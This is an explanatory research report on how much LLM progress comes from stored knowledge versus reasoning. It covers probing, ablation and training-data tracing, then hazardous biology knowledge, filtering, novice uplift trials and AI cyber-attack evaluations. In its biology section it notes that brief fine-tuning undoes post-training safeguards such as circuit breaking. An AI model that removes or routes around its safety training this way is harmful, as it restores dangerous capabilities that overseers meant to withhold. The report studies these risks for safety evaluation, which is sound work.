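If reasoning helps models recall facts, researchers can remove that benefit by including the facts in the question. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, a 2025 paper by Alan Li and colleagues, does this for science questions. The paper combines existing science benchmarks into a collection called SciReas. Its method, KRUX, extracts the relevant facts from a model's written reasoning and adds them to the prompt of the model being tested.

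Supplying the facts helped ordinary models a great deal, and the team concludes that retrieving relevant knowledge from the parameters is a major bottleneck in scientific reasoning. Models with reasoning training also benefited, so they had failed to recall some of what they needed. The team also found that training a model to reason in writing improved its recall of relevant knowledge. This agrees with the recall studies, though here the model had to find facts that the question didn't directly ask for.

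The method probably overstates how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge, because the list also shows the model which facts matter. Some items may also be intermediate conclusions rather than textbook facts. A fairer test would mix the useful facts with many true but irrelevant ones, so the model has to choose among them.

### Why the two shares need not add up

These results make it harder to tell how much progress comes from knowledge and how much from reasoning. Suppose a question requires one fact and one inference. For a hypothetical model, written reasoning raises the chance of recalling the fact from 70% to 88%, close to the rates that Calderon and colleagues measured, and the chance of making the inference from 50% to 80%. Printing the fact in the prompt makes recall certain.

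| Condition | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.35 | – |
| Fact printed in the question | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Written reasoning | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Supplying the fact produces 33% of the joint gain, and written reasoning produces 79%. These add up to 112% because reasoning recovers some of the facts that the printed question supplies. In the example at the start of this report, where knowledge and reasoning improved independently, the gains from raising each alone added up to only 71% of the total.

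The logarithmic scale doesn't help here, although it solved the problem of order in that earlier example. An examiner who asks for the fact alone sees recall rise from 70% to 88% and attributes 33% of the growth in the score to knowledge, even though the model has the same parameters and holds the same facts as before.

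## Looking for knowledge and reasoning inside the network

Test scores alone can't fully separate knowledge from reasoning, because written reasoning also improves recall. When a developer has released a model's parameters, researchers can also look inside the network. They can read the signals that a question produces, although this reveals only correlations. To find out what the model needs for a task, they can switch off some of the parameters and see which tasks suffer. They can also estimate where an ability came from by tracing an answer to the training documents that made it likely.

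Language models consist of a stack of layers, 32 in some models with 7 billion parameters. For every token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A layer's two main parts are attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms each token's numbers separately. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found many stored facts in the feed-forward networks of the lower and middle layers, and linked the upper layers to arithmetic and multi-step problems. If that division were sharp, researchers could measure knowledge and reasoning in different layers.

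### Reading the signals

A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict something from a hidden state. Wang and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model answered. For each layer, they trained a probe to pick the correct option and tested it on other questions. If the probe does better than always choosing the most common correct letter, the hidden state already contains information about the answer that a simple formula can extract.

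The team scored 16 models on 24 benchmarks but used probes on only four benchmarks and three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. SciQ and BioMixQA mainly test knowledge of science and medicine, while LogiQA and MathQA mainly test reasoning. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe beat the baseline by 69 percentage points on SciQ, 22 on BioMixQA, 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA. In the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, probes scored close to the baseline on the two reasoning tests.

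This suggests that a model often has the answer to a knowledge question by the time it has read the question, but still has to work out the answer to a reasoning question. Qwen2.5-7B's test scores fit this account. Asking it to reason in writing raised its MathQA score from 39% to 83% but left its SciQ score at about 94%. However, the probe's advantage on BioMixQA was only 4 points larger than on LogiQA. The model answered 40% of the BioMixQA questions correctly, and a probe is unlikely to find an answer that the model doesn't know. Much of this model's contrast between knowledge and reasoning questions therefore comes from SciQ, where its scores are high.

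Wang and colleagues had used different prompt templates for the two kinds of test, so they also checked whether the wording caused the contrast. On average across the three models, the knowledge tests kept their advantage under both templates.

Another pattern held up less well. The team measured how many numbers in the hidden state were close to zero, and in the lower layers this count differed visibly between benchmarks. But when they added the word "Answer:" to the end of every question, the order of the benchmarks changed a great deal, with a rank correlation of only 0.37 between the old and new orders. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly before or after this change. The team therefore draws no conclusion about the two abilities from this measure.

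One signal indicated mistakes rather than the type of task. When a model wrote a wrong answer, its attention switched more between narrow and broad focus than when it wrote a right one. In the lower layer that the team examined, a randomly chosen wrong answer on SciQ showed more of this switching than a randomly chosen right one about 71% of the time. The same pattern appeared on MathQA and LogiQA.

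Wang and colleagues did not switch off or alter any part of the network, so they stress that these patterns are associations, not mechanisms. A probe may find information that the model never uses. It may also miss information stored in a more complicated form, so its failure on LogiQA doesn't mean the hidden state contains nothing about the answer.

### Fast and slow answers

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Yang, Gao and Wu combined internal signals with a simpler comparison. They had 15 models answer each question twice, once with a single letter (fast) and once after reasoning in writing (slow). They measured knowledge by the accuracy of the fast answers, and reasoning by the difference between slow and fast accuracy. The table shows some of their results on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects.

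| Model | Fast | Slow | Wrong fast answers corrected | Right fast answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | 50.0% | 29.9% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 81.1% | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7% | 85.6% | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama 1B | 35.1% | 35.1% | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama 70B | 81.1% | 82.4% | 38.1% | 7.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size improves its knowledge more than its reasoning. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the slow score rose by 31.1 points and the fast score by 25.6, or 82% as much. For Llama, the slow score rose by 47.3 points and the fast score by 46.0, or 97% as much. Larger models corrected only slightly more of their wrong answers but changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones.

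These shares probably overstate the role of knowledge. Greenblatt's experiments with competition mathematics showed that a model can do some calculation within its layers before it writes anything, and this method counts that calculation as knowledge. Large models also have less room to improve on their fast answers. Llama 70B's fast answers were wrong on only 19% of the questions, so reasoning could add at most 19 percentage points.

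The comparison between Qwen 32B and QwQ 32B is more informative about recent progress, because QwQ is a reasoning model of the same size from the same developer. Its fast answers were slightly worse, but it corrected 55% of its wrong ones, compared with 34% for Qwen 32B. Its higher final score therefore came from what it did while writing. That may include recalling more facts, as in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, so this gain may not come purely from reasoning either.

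The benefit of slow answers also depended on the subject. Averaged over all 15 models, writing out the reasoning raised scores by 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but by only 0.5 in biology and medicine, and it lowered them by 3.0 in political science. MMLU's questions on biology and medicine may mostly test recall of facts, so the small gain doesn't show that reasoning is of little use in biological research.

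Yang and colleagues compared each layer's signals during fast and slow answers. The lower layers behaved almost identically and the higher ones diverged, so the team places knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. This is weak evidence, because the higher layers prepare the next token, which is a single letter in a fast answer and the start of a long explanation in a slow one. They would probably diverge even if reasoning took place throughout the network.

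### Switching off seldom-used components

Ablation, which means removing part of a network, can show what the model needs for a task. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is the most informative example. The study used Ai2's 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

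A feed-forward network keeps its parameters in large tables called weight matrices. Any such matrix is a sum of many simple components, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output. The team ranked these components by curvature, which is how sharply the model's loss rises when a component changes slightly.

To estimate the curvature, they ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. They scored each component by the product λμ, where μ measures how strongly its input pattern occurs in the text and λ measures how sensitive the loss is to its output pattern. The score is an average over all the text, so components that serve a single memorized passage end up near the bottom of the ranking. Suppose disturbing one component raises the loss by 0.1 on each of 1,000 passages, while disturbing another raises it by 5 on one passage and none of the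 others. The second component is vital for its one passage, but its average is only 0.005, compared with 0.1 for the first.

In two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, the team kept just enough of the highest-ranked components to account for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They then retested the model without further training.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
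|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Factual questions (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Trivia with the Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% |
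| Working out whether a logical expression is true | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The clearest results are the two on trivia, where the model's score fell 13 points when it had to answer from memory but only 4 when the text it was given contained the answers. General damage to the model would probably have lowered both scores about equally. The edit did some general damage, though, since the model's loss on ordinary text rose from 2.95 to 3.13.

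Logic held up better than anything else, but the rise on logical expressions could be chance, because the test has only 250 questions. And on some of the other reasoning tests, the original model had little ability to lose. For example, it scored 34.8% on a test of keeping track of three objects as people swap them, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

Surprisingly, arithmetic suffered even more than factual recall. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It could still set up the problem but could no longer do the sum reliably. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized such sums, or that exact calculation may need specialized components that little else uses. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a higher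 score on a mathematics test may partly come from components that behave more like stored facts than like general reasoning.

They also compared their edit with an existing method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which parameters to remove. That method reduced recitation of training text to 6.0%, while the model kept 98% of its TriviaQA score and 90% of its GSM8K score. It was less thorough than their edit, because the model still recited 60% of the historical quotations. Even so, the result shows that a model can lose much of its word-for-word memory and keep nearly all its facts.

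The curvature edit damaged recall of rare facts much more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on questions about a country's largest city hardly fell, while accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model. The edit therefore separates components by how widely the model uses them rather than by whether they hold knowledge or reasoning. Logic may have survived because so much text relies on it, and a rarely used method of reasoning could disappear along with the rare facts. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature components may contain precise and sophisticated structure.

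The location of the damage is also evidence against a simple division in which lower layers store facts and upper layers reason. Removing components from layers 23 to 25, in the upper third of the network, hurt recall but not logic. A model might store a fact in the lower layers and still need the upper ones to produce it.

### Switching off one ability at a time

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) started from abilities instead of components. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of ten abilities, including deduction, quantitative reasoning and recall of stored knowledge. For each ability, they estimated how much each feed-forward parameter mattered for these questions, set the most important 1.024% to zero, and ran ten well-known benchmarks on the damaged model.

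Their measure is the fraction of the model's above-chance score that the ablation removes. If a model scores 80% on a test where guessing gives 20%, it is 60 points above chance. An ablation that lowers the score to 74% removes 6 of those 60 points, or 0.1.

In Llama 3.1 8B, every benchmark depended on several abilities. On GSM8K, removing the parameters for stored knowledge lowered performance by 0.091, compared with 0.060 for quantitative reasoning. On LogiQA, a test of logic, removing the parameters for deduction lowered performance by only 0.019, less than the 0.033 for reasoning about time. Both results suggest that a benchmark's label doesn't reliably indicate what it measures. The GSM8K result also resembles what Merullo and colleagues found about arithmetic.

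The differences are small, however. The gap on GSM8K is about two percentage points on a test of 1,319 questions, which could easily be random variation. Outside the two programming tests, no ablation removed as much as a tenth of the model's score above chance. The published figures also don't entirely agree, since removing quantitative reasoning lowered the GSM8K score from 77.3% to 74.2%, which is a loss of 0.04 by the paper's own formula, not the published 0.06.

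Isolating a single ability with this method is also difficult. On MBPP, a test of short Python exercises, each of the ten ablations lowered the score by 0.09 to 0.13. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that programming needs a broad range of skills. It could equally mean that the ten sets of parameters overlap, or that any damage of this size hurts programming. Removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters would help distinguish these explanations.

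When the team applied the same ablation to all of the model's parameters, including those for attention, the GSM8K score fell to 9.0% and the model began to repeat itself. The attention parameters evidently support many abilities, so researchers can't study a single ability by removing them.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Ablation shows what a model uses, but not how the model learned it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the source in the training data. Measuring a document's influence on an answer exactly would mean retraining the model without that document, which would take far too much compute. They instead used influence functions, which estimate how much more or less likely the answer would become if the document counted for more in training.

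The team studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points or solving a linear equation.

For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the team found the answer there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Missing answers in the sample don't fully explain this result, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

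The influential documents for reasoning questions often explained a method. For every slope question, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers, whereas answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning mostly did not share documents in this way.

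In these cases the models used procedural knowledge. The result is good evidence that models don't retrieve whole solutions to simple problems, but it provides little evidence about how a model finds a method that no document describes.

The main weakness is the sample, which contained about 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data. It may have missed rare documents that influenced reasoning the most. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. They also left out the later training on examples of good answers, which could have taught the models to write out such steps.

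Later researchers have tested the role of procedures more directly by choosing the training data themselves. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained models on data generated by simple algorithms and found that particular kinds of data improved particular reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) used such abstract data as a warm-up before ordinary training on language, code or mathematics, and reported improvements in several fields. The data contains no facts about the world, so the benefit can't come from stored facts. These experiments support the idea that models learn reusable methods from examples, though they don't show how much of a frontier model's ability comes from such methods.

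### From small open models to frontier models

Knowledge and reasoning can be only partly separated in these models. A model can lose the components it needs to recall rare facts and word-for-word text, yet still solve short logic problems and answer questions about a text it is given. Common facts are harder to separate from general abilities, and arithmetic behaves more like recall than logic. In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) tried to improve reasoning by removing facts, but they erased only 15 links between cities and countries from a very small model, and they say the effect on reasoning remains unproven.

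It is uncertain whether frontier models are organized in the same way. The ablation experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and frontier models may have hundreds of times as many. A larger model can store more facts, so it could memorize more sums and worked solutions, but it could also learn more general methods. Ruis and colleagues found that the larger of their two models relied even less on individual documents when it reasoned. This is slight evidence for general methods, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

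Most of the models in these experiments also lacked the long RL training that frontier models receive. A frontier model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and can use one step to recall a fact and the next to apply it. A probe that reads a single hidden state before the answer begins would miss nearly all of this. The particular layers and percentages probably won't carry over to frontier models, but the broad finding that rarely used facts need specialized components probably will, because any network has to store unrelated facts somewhere.

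These experiments also describe models at one moment, so they don't measure how much of the progress came from knowledge or reasoning. Researchers could get closer by making the same edit to an older and a newer model. If the newer model still led on a reasoning test after both had lost their rarely used components, rare facts and memorized solutions probably wouldn't explain its lead. Outsiders could do this with successive open-weight models, but only the developers could do it with the leading closed ones. Tracing answers to training data would be harder still, because ranking all the pretraining data for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining.

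## Dangerous capabilities in biology and computer security

To help someone cause harm, a model needs the relevant knowledge and the ability to apply it to that person's situation. The limiting factor seems to differ between fields. In biology, researchers have kept hazardous knowledge out of a model's training data and measured what the model then couldn't do. In computer security, most of the relevant knowledge is public, so the limiting factor is more likely to be a model's ability to search, reason and persist through a long task.

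### Keeping hazardous biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with the same design, 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on ordinary text, and the others on text without most of the documents on sensitive biology. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, or at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

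The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 scientific terms. The strict version removed all flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final phase. A milder version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

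The team measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test whose scores rose with general ability in the BenchMIRT analysis. The questions cover facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four options, so the team made two stricter versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions, and the model rated each option without seeing the others.

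| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the models rated each option separately, filtering lowered their scores to about the 25% expected from guessing. When the filtered models saw all the options together, they kept at least half of their lead over guessing, perhaps because comparing options helps a model rule some out. Their general scores hardly changed, so filtering removed particular knowledge rather than general ability.

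That knowledge probably included methods as well as facts, because the list contained ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and the filter removed whole documents, including the explanations in them. The experiment therefore varied stored and procedural knowledge together.

The filtered models were also slow to learn what they had missed, even when the team fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about sensitive topics. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when it processes hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not teach the filtered models the missing material. Calderon and colleagues' distinction between storing and recalling a fact probably explains the difference. Circuit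 breaking blocks recall of facts that are still in the parameters, while a filtered model never stored most of them.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not much, less than 0.1% of what the models were trained on. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

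### Facts supplied in the prompt

The filtered models could still use hazardous facts that they were shown. The team wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well with the abstract. The filtered models' low scores without it therefore came from missing knowledge, which the prompt could supply.

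This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the team designed the questions so that a layperson with the abstract could answer them easily, and the test therefore measured little more than reading. A filtered model might still fail at a task that requires combining ten papers or noticing that one of them is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that the model adds little if a person can find the same facts with a search engine.

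### Filtering in larger models

Most frontier developers do some basic data filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that had mentioned filtering by 2025 gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The most useful evidence about larger models is therefore missing.

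Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites one study that found a form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It also raises the question of whether larger models need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each document. In a test, O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98% of the sensitive documents. If a frontier developer started with 50 times as many such documents as they did, the 2% that the list missed would equal the total in O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered data.

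A model that reasons well might also work out some of what the filter removed. Earlier research cited in *Open Technical Problems* found that language models can infer general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training data. A frontier model that knows ordinary cell biology and chemistry could do more of this than a model with 6.9 billion parameters and no reasoning training. It could not infer everything, because many results in biology have to be measured and cannot be predicted from general principles. How much hazardous knowledge a model could infer is unknown, and this determines how long filtering will remain useful as reasoning improves.

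*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead tests confining a topic to particular parameters during training and then removing those parameters. The experiments used models with at most 254 million parameters and harmless topics, such as Spanish or Wikipedia's biology articles. The researchers expect that this method, too, would leave a model able to use facts from its prompt.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower harmful behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can produce toxic text without any precise knowledge.

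### What a virology test measures

WMDP mostly covers published facts, while the Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. The version described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 279 questions, 172 of them with images. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material.

Biologists learn much of this at the bench and rarely write it down, so they call it tacit knowledge. A model that answers such a question may have picked up advice scattered across many papers and online discussions, or it may have worked out from general biology what probably went wrong. The score doesn't show which, so the test measures practical knowledge and reasoning together.

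In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Scores on this test are low for everyone because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Experts averaged 22%, which reflects the strict marking as much as any lack of knowledge. On a question with five statements, a person who judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently, would get that score.

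### Novices at a computer

High scores show what a model can do when experts have written the question. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform with a model than without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in fields such as philosophy and English, and the other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. They worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest, and used either the internet alone or the internet and several mid-2025 models.

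| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A programming task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology design task, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Across all tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times higher with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which Zhang and colleagues describe as 4.16 times more accurate. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. Strict marking also magnifies the difference. On a five-statement virology question, the novices' scores correspond to judging each statement correctly 55% of the time without AI and 77% with it.

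The design task in the last row is the most interesting for separating knowledge from reasoning. Both groups received the scientific paper the task was based on, and the advantage of AI disappeared. Zhang and colleagues think this is because people no longer had to find the relevant research. If so, the models had helped on the other tasks largely by supplying knowledge. But the models didn't receive the paper automatically, some refused to answer, and the team had accidentally left out part of the instructions. Any of these problems could have hidden a real benefit.

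Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. The novices had access to better answers than they gave, so part of their difficulty was getting those answers from the models or recognizing them. The study was small, involved no laboratory work, and was only partly randomized, since the ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI.

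### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of hands-on work is a randomized trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, working without instruction on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the leading models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 had only the internet.

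The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

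These intervals are too wide to show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely. In the pooled estimate, the effect was probably below 2.6-fold, while the same generation of models had raised novices' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test more than fivefold.

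### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

One explanation is that a lack of hands-on skill held the novices back. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a novice has to recognize them under a microscope. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, which suggests they needed demonstrations more than text. Another explanation is that novices didn't know what to ask. Benchmark questions contain the right technical terms and the relevant details, while a novice may leave out the detail that matters. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

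*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the AI group's conversations and notebooks, shows that the models' advice was also often wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, produced the analysis with the research institute RAND. It focuses on a step that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing suitable materials from a supplied collection by comparing DNA sequences.

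Of the 56 people the trial recorded as having requested the right materials, 12 completed the task. This 21% success rate made laboratory work look like the main obstacle, but many of the 56 had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%.

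Missing facts don't explain these errors well, because the sequences contained the information needed to choose. The models had to compare the sequences and apply a standard method, which takes reasoning and procedural knowledge. However, some people may not have given the model all the sequences. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and they report that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes. A repeat of the trial with newer models could therefore find more uplift, even if those models had stored no more knowledge of biology.

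Biologists disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that it is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the planners had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though the trial spared them the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

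Even a large improvement in laboratory skill would be only one part of the risk. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that a future trial showing fivefold uplift would be associated with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Long attacks on simulated networks

Security tests usually measure what a model can do alone, so they don't rely on novices to ask the right questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network, and another, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In tests in spring 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts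 and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

With so few attempts, the difference between the two models could be due to chance. It could also come from a small difference in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get each step right 96.3% of the time to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4% of the time to finish 6 in 10. Real attempts are less simple because a model can notice a failed step and try another way, which is part of what the test measures.

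A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. AISI points out that its estimate of what frontier models can do can change between versions of the same model. The versions probably share a base model, in which case extra knowledge from pretraining doesn't explain the improvement. Further RL could have taught the newer version better methods or made it more persistent.

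The effect of computation supports the same view. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computation spent on an attempt improved performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau. Extra computation gives a model more time to explore, test and correct its ideas without adding facts to its parameters, though it may also help the model recall what it has already stored.

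AISI's estimates of task length also depend on how many tokens a model can use. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports. Those tests capped the number of tokens. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, models without the cap would succeed so often that AISI could no longer calculate the length reliably. The cap had therefore stopped models that already knew enough to finish the tasks.

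In another AISI experiment, models looked for weaknesses in a shared computing system. One model, using less than £150 in tokens, found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. AISI reports that the attack combined five independent steps. The institute's engineers could follow the attack but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The hard part was finding the combination, as in many of the mathematical proofs.

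### The PHP flaws

AI has also found serious flaws in software that people have examined for decades. The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes them as remote code execution flaws, which let an attacker run programs on someone else's server. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

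Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the flaws had survived for years. AI helped researchers turn them into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs. Many operators took their websites offline as a precaution, which doesn't show that anyone had broken into the sites.

PHP's source code is public, so people and models both had the information needed to find the flaws. As with HAWK, a model couldn't have recalled an answer that nobody had published, but it could have recognized a pattern from older flaws in other programs. Thoroughness may have mattered as much as insight, because a model can examine every part of a large program with the same care, while a human expert has to guess which parts deserve attention. The public accounts don't show how much each of these factors mattered, or how much of the success was due to the people who directed the audits.

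### Comparing the two fields

The evidence supports only a limited contrast between biology's need for knowledge and computer security's need for reasoning. In biology, missing knowledge clearly limited the small filtered models. Frontier models that outscore virologists have much of that knowledge, but they also failed at applying it in the laboratory trial. In security, the results on longer attempts are good evidence that stored facts are no longer the main limit for the strongest models. Knowledge still matters there, because a model that knew nothing about networks would fail at the first step.

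Models also get feedback faster in computer security than in biology. A command on a simulated network usually works or fails within seconds, so a model can try hundreds of ideas. An experiment with living cells can take days, and a novice may not be able to tell the model what happened. Faster progress in security may be due as much to this faster feedback, both during the task and during RL, as to a smaller need for stored knowledge.

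This evidence comes from only a few studies, which are hard to compare. The biology trials tested people who used mid-2025 models, while the cyber ranges tested 2026 models working alone. The only detailed filtering experiment used models far below the frontier and removed only biology texts from their training data. A closer comparison would also filter out security texts, then test the model on a cyber range with and without a reference manual. Such a filter would be hard to build because ordinary lessons on programming and network administration contain much of what an attacker needs to know.

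## What each share implies for forecasts

A lack of stored knowledge seems to limit AI models more in biology than in computer security. If so, progress in the two fields should depend on different things, arrive at different times and reach small models at different speeds. Some of these expectations fit the evidence better than others.

### Expectations and how they have fared

A capability that depends on stored facts should grow with the size of the model and its training text. This expectation has held up best. On Bojie Li's obscure questions, open models gained about 16 points for every tenfold increase in size and almost nothing from a later release date. A forecaster who knew that a developer's next model would be three times as large could therefore expect it to score about 8 points higher. But developers rarely disclose model sizes, and scores also depend on the training text.

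If a capability depends on stored knowledge, removing the relevant text from the training data should remove that capability and leave others intact, as it did in the small models trained without sensitive biology. Filtering should do less against a capability that depends on reasoning, because a model could infer or look up some of the missing facts. The most useful experiment for forecasters would be to filter the training data of a frontier-sized model and then give the model full reasoning training.

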